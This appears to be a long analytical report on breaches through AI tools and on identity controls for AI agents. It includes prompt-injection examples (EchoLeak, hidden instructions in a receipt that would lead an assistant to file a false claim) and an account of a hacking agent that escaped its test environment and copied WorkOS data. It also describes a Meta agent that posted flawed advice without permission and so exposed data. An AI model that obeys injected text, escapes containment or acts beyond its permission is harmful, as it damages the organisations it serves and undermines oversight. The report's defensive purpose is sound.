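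Suppose an attacker sends 100,000 malicious emails to companies that use the same assistant. The assistant reads them all, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deceiving it. On average, 100 emails succeed. The chance that none succeeds is effectively zero, and the attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 693 emails.

An attacker's email can steal data only if the assistant has a way to send that data out. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way for data to leave. An email assistant can hardly work without the first two, but it may not need the third.

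| Assistant | Emails that deceive it | Emails that leak data |
|---|---|---|
| Can send data out | 100 | 100 |
| Can send data out, but its model is ten times harder to deceive | 10 | 10 |
| Cannot send data out | 100 | 0 |
| Has a block on sending, but the attacker knows a way around it | 100 | 100 |

In this example, closing the route by which data leaves gives more protection than a tenfold improvement in the model. But the route has to be closed completely, because an attacker who finds a gap can use it in every successful email, as an attacker using EchoLeak could have done with the Teams service.

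Assuming that each email succeeds or fails independently favours the defender. An attacker may send everyone the same text, and the same model will often respond to it in much the same way. If one wording in 1,000 works almost every time and the rest never do, the average success rate is still about 1 in 1,000. But an attacker who finds that wording by practising on their own copy of the assistant could deceive it with nearly all 100,000 emails. The average rate in a system card is a poor guide to the risk from this attacker, who needs only the best attack. Even so, an assistant with no way to send data out would not leak any.

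The assistant could still cause harm inside the company. The 100 successful emails might make it leave a complaint out of a summary, or delete files if it has permission. They could also make it give the attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's, and an employee who relied on that answer would pay the attacker.

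## How common breaches through AI tools are

Well-known breaches are a poor guide to how often breaches happen, because some became well known only when the victims published detailed accounts. More than half of the companies that publicly said the Drift campaign affected them were security vendors, probably because security vendors are more willing to disclose breaches rather than because the attackers preferred them.

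Two annual studies count breaches more widely. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (Verizon, 2026) uses records from almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers. Verizon is a telecoms company that also sells security services. IBM (2026), which sells security software, paid the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, to study organisations that had suffered a breach.

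| | Verizon | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | More than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries | 602 breached organisations in 16 countries and regions |
| Period | November 2024 to October 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
| Main result for AI tools | A third party played a part in 48% of breaches | About one in five organisations reported an attack on AI models or applications |

Both periods included the Drift thefts of August 2025 but ended before the breaches at LiteLLM, Vercel and Fireworks became public. The next editions will give a better picture of 2026.

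### Breaches that involve a third party

Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports that third parties played a part in 30% of breaches, up from 15% in the previous edition. Verizon counts a breach only if an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data, so each of the roughly 700 organisations that Drift potentially exposed would count only if data theft was confirmed there.

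SOCRadar, a security company, notes that the third-party category includes attacks through a flaw in a vendor's software. A company that loses data because it didn't update its firewall can therefore be counted in the same 48% as a Drift customer. Software flaws were the most common way in, at 31%, while abused credentials accounted for 13%. Stolen integration tokens may be a small part of the third-party total.

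Verizon's main findings don't include the share of breaches that came through AI tools. Verizon would probably count a breach like Drift's as a third-party breach, without showing that the supplier sold an AI product.

According to Cycode, which sells software-security tools, IBM also found that supply-chain compromise was the second most common way in, and that victims took an average of 258 days to identify and contain it. The average for all breaches was 247 days. One likely reason is that customers often have to wait for the supplier to discover the intrusion, as Notion did with Fireworks.

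### Attacks on AI models and applications

Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, gives IBM's exact figure as 21%, up from 13% a year earlier. That is about 126 of the 602 organisations in the sample. All of them had suffered a breach, so the figure is a share of breached organisations, not of all companies. If, for example, 5% of companies had a breach in a given year and 21% of those reported an attack on AI, that would be about 1% of all companies.

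The increase is probably too large to be due to chance, but it may partly reflect wider use of AI. Verizon found that the share of employees who regularly used AI on work devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year. More companies had AI systems that someone could attack, so the risk to each system may not have risen.

The two most common causes IBM found were compromised APIs, applications or plugins and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. IBM's findings on causes agree with most of the cases from 2025 and 2026. Its *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports similar incident rates for open-source models and models from outside vendors. It concludes that many of the breaches came from weaknesses in the surrounding systems, not from flaws in a particular model.

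IBM also reports an average loss of $5.89 million from prompt injection attacks. This is some evidence that prompt injection has had real victims, whereas nobody has identified any for EchoLeak. The average must come from a small group, though, since only about 126 organisations reported an attack on AI of any kind. The average loss from model inversion, in which attackers reconstruct private training data from a model's answers, was slightly higher at $6.07 million.

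### What the 92% without access controls shows

In the 2026 edition, 92% of the organisations that reported an attack on AI lacked proper access controls for their AI systems, down from 97% in the previous edition. News reports repeated the 97% figure widely, but it came from a small base. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* puts that year's sample at 600 organisations, of which 13%, or about 78, had an AI-related breach. IBM (2025) acknowledged that the affected group was a small part of the sample. About two of the 78 had proper controls, compared with about ten of 126 in the 2026 edition, so the fall from 97% to 92% could easily be chance.

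The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many other organisations also lacked controls. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that only 40% of the whole sample used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures measure the same controls, the sample divides roughly as follows:

| | Organisations | Reported an attack on AI |
|---|---|---|
| With AI access controls | 241 | 10 (4%) |
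| Without them | 361 | 116 (32%) |

The difference is large, but it does not prove that the controls prevented attacks. Organisations that restrict access to AI probably take other precautions too, and those that have just suffered an attack may judge their own controls more harshly. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* also notes that IBM's study links identity controls to lower costs without establishing causation.

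The controls include multifactor authentication and role-based access, which limits people to what their job requires. Multifactor authentication does not stop an attacker from using stolen tokens like Drift's, but narrower access limits what the attacker can take.

### Unapproved tools and uncounted identities

Verizon's figure of 45% for regular AI use includes both authorised and unauthorised tools. But the summary of its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says that use of "unapproved" AI had tripled to 45%. A reader of the summary would conclude that nearly half of employees were breaking the rules.

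Of the people who used AI on work devices, 67% used non-corporate accounts. If that share also holds for regular users, about 30% of employees regularly used AI through accounts their employer did not control. Some employers may have allowed this.

Verizon also examined alerts from software that watches for confidential data leaving a company. Use of unapproved AI was the third most common non-malicious action by insiders, who most often submitted source code. These alerts concern text and files that employees uploaded, so they provide little information about lasting access grants like the one behind the Vercel breach.

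IBM's study also found that unapproved AI tools were involved in 43% of security incidents, more than double the previous share, according to TechCentral.ie's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks*. The figure for attacks on AI was lower, at 21%, probably because an employee can leak data through a chatbot without anyone attacking it. Only 38% of organisations required IT department approval before deploying AI, down from 45%.

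IBM reports that fewer than half of organisations actively secure their non-human identities. This figure does not measure how many such identities organisations have. IBM describes them as difficult to inventory, and a company that cannot list its tokens and service accounts cannot give a reliable count in a survey. IBM sells products for managing non-human identities, so it benefits if customers believe these identities are poorly secured.

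### AI as the attacker and AI as the target

An "AI breach" can mean that the attacker used AI or that the attacker targeted an AI system. IBM measures both, and in its study attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, mostly for deepfake impersonation and to create malware. Either kind of breach can happen without the other. An attacker can use a cloned voice on the phone to steal money from a company that has no AI tools, or use an ordinary script to steal the keys in an AI gateway.

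The average cost of a data breach was $4.99 million. For incidents in which AI was involved on the victim's side, the average was $5.33 million, according to Joos (2026), in *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*. IBM's average for AI-enabled attacks was $6 million, which Security Management's headline mistakenly gave as the average for all data breaches.

Two breaches from October 2026 show why it matters to distinguish breaches through AI tools from those that only resemble them. An AI agent broke into WorkOS, but it did not get in through an AI tool at the company. At Qubole, an intruder abused a supplier's access much as the Drift attackers had, but the supplier was a data-processing platform, not an AI tool.

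| Case | Did the intruder use AI? | Was the way in an AI product? | Did anyone misdirect a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Cloudflare says so | Yes | No |
| EchoLeak | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| WorkOS | Yes, the intruder was an agent | No | No |
| Qubole | Not established | No | No |

### WorkOS: an agent that left its test environment

WorkOS sells software that manages logins and permissions for other companies' applications. On 30 October one of its employees noticed unusually heavy use of a system connected to an internal sales tool. Someone had copied customers' contact details, account histories and excerpts from sales calls and support discussions.

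WorkOS said in its first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), that the intruder had used an AI-assisted hacking framework, and the notice included a passage on the rise of "agentic attacks". Two days later, Arghire (2026) published *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*. The article's summary grouped attackers' use of AI with the theft of AI access tokens. Stealing such tokens was the aim of much of that autumn's wave of attacks on AI developer platforms.

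WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 6 November, explained what had happened. A security researcher had been using a framework called Artex to test how well an AI agent could hack, and the agent had escaped its isolated test environment. The researcher came forward with evidence, which an independent forensics firm matched to WorkOS's logs. The researcher also said they had deleted the data and shared it with nobody, which is harder for an outsider to check.

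WorkOS named four weaknesses in the tool:

- Anyone on the internet could send requests to its API.
- The API accepted a weak, predictable credential meant only for developers' own machines.
- Nothing limited how quickly a visitor could request records.
- Monitoring missed the agent's first access on 25 October, and the employee noticed the activity only after the bulk copying had ended.

A person with a simple script could have exploited all of these. WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger protections, but not this one. The agent may have found the API sooner than a person would have, but the company would have had to make the same repairs after a human break-in.

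The escape itself had precedents in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

### Qubole: trusted access that customers had forgotten

Qubole processes data inside its customers' AWS accounts. Each customer creates a role, which is a set of permissions that Qubole's AWS account can take on. To use the role, Qubole sends AWS a request with an identifier agreed with the customer and receives temporary credentials.

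Between 14 and 26 October, an intruder with credentials from Qubole's AWS account did the same thing. Morrow, Johnstone and Read investigated the attack for Wiz after the data-security company Sentra spotted it (*Trusted by Default*, 2026). All the role requests they attributed to the intruder included an identifier, and all succeeded. The intruder then collected passwords and keys, tested whether they worked, and downloaded stored files, sometimes entire storage buckets.

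Most of these roles were no longer in use. In most of the affected accounts Wiz examined, the intruder's requests were the only ones from Qubole's account that month. The customers had left the permission in place after they stopped needing it, as Zscaler had with its Drift token. Deleting the unused roles would have protected these customers from this route.

Temporary credentials did not help, because the intruder could request new ones as long as the customer's role trusted Qubole. Restricting access by IP address might have worked better, because the intruder connected through a commercial VPN and a rented server, while at least some of Qubole's legitimate traffic came from AWS.

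A count of AI breaches would probably exclude Qubole and might include WorkOS. Qubole is still the more useful case for a company deciding how to control its AI tools, because many AI suppliers hold the same kind of standing access.

### Faster attacks on old weaknesses

The UK's NCSC reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers' agents worked faster and more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run. Artex, the framework in the WorkOS case, was receiving the most attention.

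The NCSC judged that good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. It also described the agents as noisy and therefore easy to detect, but only if someone is watching. At WorkOS, five days passed between the first access and its discovery.

These findings are about the tools attackers use, so they do not show how often attackers target AI products or how secure those products are. But they suggest that AI suppliers and their customers have less time to fix mistakes. The NCSC warned that an attacker can now find "a forgotten key or an unprotected API" in minutes. It is therefore becoming more dangerous to leave a leaked key active, as happened with LiteLLM's master key, which still worked after 136 days.

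The two kinds of AI breach can also contribute to each other. The NCSC said attackers ran their agents on cheap open models or on access from illegal API resellers. A company that loses its model keys may therefore end up paying for attacks on other companies.

The November findings cover what attackers had done by then, when old weaknesses were still enough to get them in. AI tools also have new weaknesses, such as prompt injection, which better passwords and faster updates will not remove.

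Attackers may also become more inventive. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that on 1 December the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The test had no planted flaw. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, although the test measured what the models could do, not what criminals were already doing with them.

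## Identity and access rules for AI agents

Stolen or forgotten credentials led to most of the breaches of 2025 and 2026. At Meta in 2026, an AI agent contributed to a serious data exposure without any theft. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without the colleague's permission. The advice was flawed, and when the engineer followed it, large amounts of data became visible to staff who were not authorised to see it.

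*A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the AI Incident Database's copy of a report by The Verge, reported that the incident exposed company and user data for almost two hours. ITPro reported more than two hours. Meta confirmed the incident and rated it "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

The agent had valid access to post on the forum, and the engineer had valid access to make the change that exposed the data. The agent's answer could do no damage until a person acted on it, but the engineer trusted it. Meta could have let the agent read the forum but not post there. It could also have required a second person to check any change that lets more people see sensitive data. That check would also have caught the mistake if the bad advice had come from a human colleague.

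After an incident like this, investigators need to know which actions an agent took and for whom. Whether they can find out depends on the identity the agent uses.

### Whose identity an agent uses

The simplest design lets an agent act as its user. The agent presents the user's own token, so every service applies the user's existing permissions, and the agent can't open anything that the user can't. The company has no new accounts to manage. However, the agent can reach everything the user can, including systems unrelated to the task. If a file disappears, the log shows the user's name whether the user or the agent deleted it.

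An agent can instead have its own identity. This suits work with no user present, such as the nightly job that sorts complaints. The company can limit the agent's permissions to that job and switch it off without locking anybody out. The design works badly when many people share one agent, because the confused deputy problem recurs. An assistant that answers questions about salaries for both managers and junior staff needs access to everything that any of them may see, and must then decide what to tell each person.

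In a third design, the agent acts under its own identity on behalf of a named user. A service receives both identities and can require both to have permission. The salary assistant could then open a manager's files only while working for that manager. But every service has to handle requests that carry two identities, and a lot of older software recognises only one account at a time.

| | As the user | As itself | As itself, for a named user |
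|---|---|---|---|
| The log records | The user | The agent | Both |
| Who normally answers for a mistake | The user, even if the agent made it | The agent's owner | The user for the instruction, the owner for how the agent carried it out |
| Work for administrators | Very little | An owner, permissions and an end date for each agent | The same, plus rules on who may delegate what |

The extra administration is worthwhile for an assistant that sends messages, changes records or spends money, because someone may later dispute what it did. It is less useful for an assistant that only summarises its user's own mail.

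### One expense claim, from sign-in to expiry

Suppose an employee, Maria, asks an assistant to claim €180 for a train ticket. Her company wants the assistant to act on her behalf under its own identity. It can do this with three published extensions to OAuth, known by their numbers in the RFC series of internet standards documents:

1. Maria logs in through the company's identity provider, the system that checks its employees' logins, and uses a second factor. The assistant receives a token that identifies her. It also has a credential of its own, which its cloud platform renews automatically.
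2. The assistant sends both to the company's authorisation server and asks for a new token for this task. RFC 8693, the standard for token exchange, calls Maria's token the subject token and the assistant's credential the actor token. The server checks that this assistant may submit claims for Maria.
3. The request also names the expenses system as the place where the assistant will use the token, as RFC 8707 allows. The server records this in the new token, so the payroll system should reject it.
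4. The server links the new token to a secret key that the assistant holds. It follows RFC 9449, the standard for DPoP, which Okta recommended after the Drift thefts.
5. The assistant submits the claim. The expenses system reads Maria's name in the token's subject field and the assistant's in its actor field, then saves the claim as unpaid.
6. The assistant's token does not cover payment. The expenses system shows Maria's manager the amount, the receipt and the bank account, and pays only if the manager approves.
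7. The log records Maria, the assistant, the manager, the claim number and the time of each step. The token expires after ten minutes, and the assistant has no refresh token with which to get another.

The actor field can easily be missing, because RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only Maria. A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise token exchange even if its product doesn't record the agent in the log.

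Agents may also pass work to other agents. If the assistant asked a travel agent program to check the fare, that program's token could list the program as the current actor, with the assistant nested inside that entry as an earlier actor. Under RFC 8693, services base access decisions on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. An investigator could trace the whole chain afterwards, but a service that followed the standard would not refuse a request just because an untrusted agent had handled it earlier.

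With DPoP, the assistant uses its key to sign a short statement for each request. The statement contains the type of request, the web address, the time and a fingerprint of the token. The expenses system checks the signature against the key linked to the token. A statement copied from one request will not be valid for a different one.

The approval in step 6 is useful only if the manager sees the real claim. If the assistant's model wrote the summary and had been misled, the summary could show a €1,800 claim as €180. The expenses system should therefore build the approval screen from its own records and cancel the approval if anyone changes the claim afterwards.

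### How much a stolen token would expose

A standing refresh token would let the assistant file the same claim with much less effort. The following example compares what a thief could gain from each design. It assumes that:

- 500 employees use the assistant, and each has 12 claims on file
- each employee files two new claims a month, always during working hours
- a thief copies the assistant's stored tokens and its own credentials on a working day
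- the company cancels the stolen tokens 12 days later, the time from the first known Drift thefts to the revocation of Drift's Salesforce tokens
- the assistant deletes each employee's sign-in token as soon as it has exchanged it
- the company does not use DPoP.

The assistant needs 1,000 task tokens a month, each live for ten minutes, for a total of 10,000 minutes. A month of 21 eight-hour days has 10,080 minutes, so the thief would find about one live token on average.

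| | Refresh tokens | Ten-minute tokens for one employee's claims | Ten-minute tokens for all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable tokens in the stolen copy | 500 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Claims the thief can read | 6,000 | 12 | 6,000 |
| Time the tokens keep working | 288 hours | Less than 10 minutes | Less than 10 minutes |

The last column shows that a short token lifetime gives little protection unless the token's scope is also narrow. The Drift attackers exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in under four minutes, so a thief with a ten-minute token could probably copy all 6,000 claims before it expired.

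An intruder who stays inside the assistant's servers could also collect new tokens as they arrive. The assistant would receive about 400 in 12 days, enough to expose up to 4,800 claims if each token came from a different employee. DPoP would not help if the assistant's key was on the same server. But once the company removed the intruder, the stolen tokens would soon expire, whereas stolen refresh tokens would keep working until someone cancelled them.

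### Why fixed application secrets should go

Applications need to prove their identity when they ask for tokens. Many use an application secret, a fixed string that works like a password. If an administrator has given the application permissions that it can use with no user present, anyone who finds the secret can request tokens as the application as often as they like.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reported that attackers had been searching GitHub for exposed secrets with Artex, the hacking framework used in the WorkOS break-in. AI agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the victims' systems. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reported that the sign-ins began on 28 October and came from a single IP address. In one case the intruders stole credentials, copied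 data from Azure's Key Vault and file storage, and used the victim's Azure AI services.

An agent can search public code continuously and test each secret it finds, so revoking a leaked secret the next morning may be too late.

An earlier attack showed how far one application's credential can reach. ConnectWise sells software to firms that manage other companies' computers. Its Cloud Backup product, which is not an AI tool, copies data from Microsoft 365. In October 2026 an attacker used the product's credential to enter customers' tenants, the separate areas that organisations have in Microsoft's cloud. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) reported 162 tenants confirmed by 16 October. In November, Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) put the number at nearly 1,000. Microsoft's *AI-driven,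 large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed the campaign to a group the company calls Storm-0940, which had used Artex to speed it up.

*Principal Problems* (Robinson, 2026) traced the credential's reach to how Microsoft handles applications that serve many organisations. The vendor registers its application once, in its own tenant. Each customer's tenant then gets a service principal, a local identity that holds the permissions that customer has granted. The customer controls these permissions, but the vendor holds a single credential that works for every customer.

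A backup product needs permission to read mailboxes, files and chats to copy them, and to write to them to restore them, and the attacker gained both permissions. IntelFusions noted that the sign-ins involved no user, device or second factor, and that the attacker moved from one tenant to the next within seconds. The requests came from a hosting company's IP address instead of the usual Azure ones, so an address restriction like Okta's might have blocked them.

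Removing fixed secrets would have defeated the GitHub searches but perhaps not the ConnectWise attack. The ConnectWise attacker used a client assertion, a signed statement that an application presents in place of a secret string. Signing is safer because the key never has to leave the vendor's system, but an intruder who can copy the key or make the system sign gets the same access. A separate credential for each customer would have limited the damage better.

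A company can often replace fixed secrets with managed identities in its own applications. The applications' permissions still need to be narrow, because malware on the same machine can also request tokens, as the tampered Agent Framework packages tried to do.

AI tools have added to the number of exposed secrets. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files posted publicly on GitHub. It confirmed that 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. It partly blamed quick-start guides that tell developers to paste credentials into these files.

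### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Anthropic, which created MCP, announced the final version of the protocol's current rules on 28 July 2026. Its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of MCP development kits at over 400 million, four times the number at the start of the year. Developers and automated systems make these downloads, so the total does not show how many servers check who is connecting.

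Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets rules for servers that support it and that clients reach over the web. A server that runs on the user's own machine should usually take its credentials from the environment instead, which may mean the kind of environment variable that several attackers collected in 2026.

The rules for web servers follow the OAuth 2.1 draft. An assistant must name the MCP server it wants a token for, as in RFC 8707, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other server. A server also must not pass the assistant's token to another service. If an MCP server for expenses needs to call a separate payments system, it has to get a different token for that system. Otherwise a careless or dishonest server could use one customer token in several places.

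The assistant must also check which authorisation server it is using. It may connect to dozens of MCP servers run by different companies, and a malicious one could try to trick it into handing over an authorisation code from an honest one. The client therefore records the expected server before sending the user to log in, then compares it with the name in the reply. For now, authorisation servers are only advised to include that name. Tabata (2026) explained in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that such relationships need clear rules because one request may involve a user, a host application and several clients and servers, some of them in different organisations.

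MCP applies least privilege by giving an assistant few permissions at first and adding more when a task needs them. If an assistant that can read files tries to change one, the server refuses and lists the missing scope. The assistant can then ask the user for a new token. This is better than requesting everything at the start, as Context.ai's "Allow All" did. But the assistant should include its earlier scopes in the new request to avoid losing them, so its access tends to grow over time. A company that wants permissions to end with each task has to add that rule itself.

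The core rules do not cover all of Maria's expense claim. Their examples use bearer tokens, and the standards they build on do not include RFC 8693 or RFC 9449. Optional extensions can fill some of the gaps. In June 2026 MCP gained one called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. rohitraj.tech's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026) says it lets a company's identity provider grant access to every approved server at login. Employees no longer see a consent screen for each tool, and administrators can decide centrally what to allow. However, employees may get access through an assistant to servers they never use.

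### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Entra is Microsoft's system for managing logins and permissions. Its Agent ID feature gives AI agents identities that administrators can tell apart from those of people and ordinary applications. In November 2026 some parts of the feature were ready for general use and others were still in preview, so *Entra Agent IDs* (Bertram, 2026) advised companies to check each part's status before relying on it.

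The system has four kinds of object. A blueprint is a template for a type of agent, such as an expenses assistant. A blueprint principal represents that template in a particular tenant. An agent identity belongs to an individual agent made from the template. Some agents also have an agent user, an account that lets them use services designed for people, such as a mailbox.

The blueprint holds the credential and uses it to get tokens for all of its agents, whose identities have no passwords or keys of their own. Administrators can therefore replace one credential instead of hundreds, and can apply rules or block access for a whole type of agent at once. But a thief who steals that credential may be able to act as every agent made from the blueprint.

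Bertram warned that a blueprint's credential works in every tenant that trusts the blueprint. The ConnectWise attack exploited this weakness, which matters most for suppliers that offer one agent to many customers. Bertram advised companies to keep no standing credentials on blueprints and to use separate blueprints for agents that should not share access.

Other weaknesses come from how the feature fits into Microsoft's older systems. Entra blocks agents from holding some dangerous permissions, but the restrictions cover only part of Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data. They do not apply to Azure, which has a separate permission system. An agent that looks restricted to an administrator in Entra could therefore still have wide powers over the company's servers.

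Bertram also recommended giving every agent an expiry date and a sponsor who is responsible for it. The expiry date deals with forgotten access, such as the access Zscaler left with Drift and Qubole's customers left with Qubole. If nobody renews an agent, it loses its access without an administrator having to notice that it is no longer needed. If a sponsor is leaving the company, someone else has to take over the role before they go.

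### Which rules are final

NIST's work on agent identity is at a much earlier stage than the products it might guide. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper NIST published in February 2026, proposed a project to show, with commercial products, how companies could identify agents, link them to users and record what they do. The project would produce a practice guide.

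In the paper, NIST asked for comments on several unsolved problems, including how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and how to limit the harm after a successful prompt injection. It also asked how to treat an answer that combines documents from different places. Maria may have permission to read each document, but the combined answer could reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

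NIST's project would exclude both agents from outside the company and systems that only use retrieval-augmented generation, the technique by which Microsoft 365 Copilot found the attacker's email in EchoLeak. The project's lessons on prompt injection might still apply to them, but NIST chose to focus on agents that take actions inside a company.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that more than 600 formal responses followed. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has published a summary of the comments and is collecting more, but its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the draft project description as a later step. NIST has also explained its thinking in blog posts, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), but these are not standards.

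NIST's guideline on protecting tokens is further along. Jadhav (2026) reported in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guideline covers how services issue, check and revoke tokens, including API tokens. It applies to agents because they use the same tokens as other software.

| Rules or product | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| RFC 8693, RFC 8707 and RFC 9449 | Published standards; each service decides whether to support them |
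| OAuth 2.1 | Draft, though MCP already relies on it |
| MCP authorisation rules of July 2026 | Final, but optional |
| NIST guideline on protecting tokens | Final; written for US federal agencies and their cloud providers |
| NIST project on agent identity | Concept paper and comments |
| AAuth (two proposals) and AIMS | Drafts |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Product on the market, with some features in preview |

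### Whether existing OAuth is enough

Supporters of existing OAuth can point to Maria's expense claim, which needs no new protocol. The standards for token exchange and for limiting a token to one service date from 2020, and DPoP from 2023. The breaches of 2025 and 2026 also give little reason to replace these standards. Drift's tokens worked for anyone who copied them, a Vercel employee gave an outside tool very broad access, and ConnectWise's credential worked across hundreds of tenants. Existing standards offered ways to reduce the first two problems, and a new protocol would have helped only the organisations that adopted it.

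The opposing argument is that OAuth was designed for applications with predictable needs. A developer registers the application, lists the scopes it requires and sends the user to a consent screen. An agent may choose its steps as it works, continue for days after the user has logged off, and hand part of the task to an agent at another company. The user cannot give informed consent to steps that nobody has planned yet. A scope such as "send email" also does not specify which email, to whom or why.

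In its 2025 paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, considered current standards suitable for relatively simple agents within one organisation's systems. It saw more serious gaps for agents that work unattended, cross organisational boundaries or delegate to other agents. It also argued that agents should act under delegated authority, with both the agent and the user visible, instead of impersonating their users.

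Companies and industry groups that wrote to NIST in early 2026 broadly shared this view, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). They saw NIST's existing digital identity guidelines as the foundation, but incomplete for agents. Several wanted each agent to have its own verifiable credentials, limited permissions and very fast revocation. Some, including Okta and Cloudflare, sell products that provide these controls.

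The new proposals disagree on how much to change. Flanagan (2026) compared three of them in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* Two are called AAuth. One of these comes from Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, and has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. The third proposal, the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), comes from an Internet Engineering Task Force group that works on identities for running software.

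A company that uses agents only on its own systems has little reason to wait for these drafts. If its software supports this, it can already limit tokens to one service, bind them to their holder and record both the user and the agent. The case for new rules is stronger when agents from different companies deal with each other, because the companies need to agree on what an agent may delegate and how to withdraw that permission along the whole chain.

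### Deceived agents and tired approvers

None of these identity rules stops prompt injection. Suppose Maria's receipt contains hidden instructions for the assistant to claim €1,800 and use a different bank account. As in EchoLeak, every identity check succeeds. A ten-minute lifetime does not help, since filing the false claim takes a few seconds.

Narrow permissions limit the damage. The deceived assistant can file a false claim, but it cannot pay the claim, read the payroll or email the receipts to a stranger. The log would also show that the assistant filed the claim, which could spare Maria an accusation of fraud. The manager is the last defence and may notice the wrong amount or account.

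Managers who receive too many approval requests stop reading them. If an AI assistant makes 40 requests a day and one in 4,000 is harmful, the approver sees a harmful one about every 100 working days, after approving thousands without any bad result. Reading each request carefully for 30 seconds would take 20 minutes a day, and few people would keep that up.

Attackers have exploited this habit before. In 2022 an intruder who had an Uber contractor's password tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one. The contractor had strong reason to be suspicious, because they had not tried to log in. An employee who has just given an assistant a task expects it to ask for permission, so they are probably less suspicious.

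Narrow scopes can lead to more permission requests, because an assistant that starts with few permissions has to ask for others as it works. The MCP rules advise servers to request all the permissions for an operation together, and warn that badly chosen scopes may lead to frequent interruptions for users.

A company can require human approval only for actions where a mistake would be harmful or hard to undo, such as payments, messages to new recipients and changes to who can see data. If these made up two of the 40 daily requests, the approver would spend one minute a day on approvals instead of 20. Fixed rules could handle the rest. For example, the expenses system could accept a train fare below €200 if it matches a payment on Maria's company card, and refuse any bank account that is not already in her employee record. The second rule would stop the hidden instruction in her receipt even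 if nobody noticed it.

Some harmful actions will fall outside the chosen categories, and the company will not see them in advance, but it can make more of them reversible. An email system can hold an agent's messages for a few minutes before sending them, and a file system can keep deleted files for a month. Neither measure would have been enough at Meta, because people had already seen the data and hiding it again could not undo that. Changes that expose sensitive data are therefore among the few that should always wait for a second person, even when the first is sure that the agent's advice is correct.

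## Supplier rules and recovery when an AI provider fails

Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with an AI supplier's credentials. The customer also needs to learn of a breach quickly and have a way to keep working without the supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies to plan for this.

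DORA regulates the use of ICT (information and communication technology) services, which its text on EUR-Lex defines as digital and data services that a supplier provides through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. This definition is broad enough to include a model API. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, has issued guidance on AI under DORA. According to Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), banks must bring AI systems fully into their existing rules for governance, testing and suppliers.

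### One fraud assistant under DORA

Suppose a bank receives 2,000 reports of suspected card fraud a day. It builds an assistant that uses a model API to rank them, so staff can deal with the most urgent first. The model provider rents its servers from a cloud company.

The bank must first decide whether the assistant supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. Fraud handling probably qualifies and summarising meetings probably doesn't. DORA's strictest supplier rules apply only to services that support these functions, so a bank that wants less work has a reason to classify a tool as unimportant.

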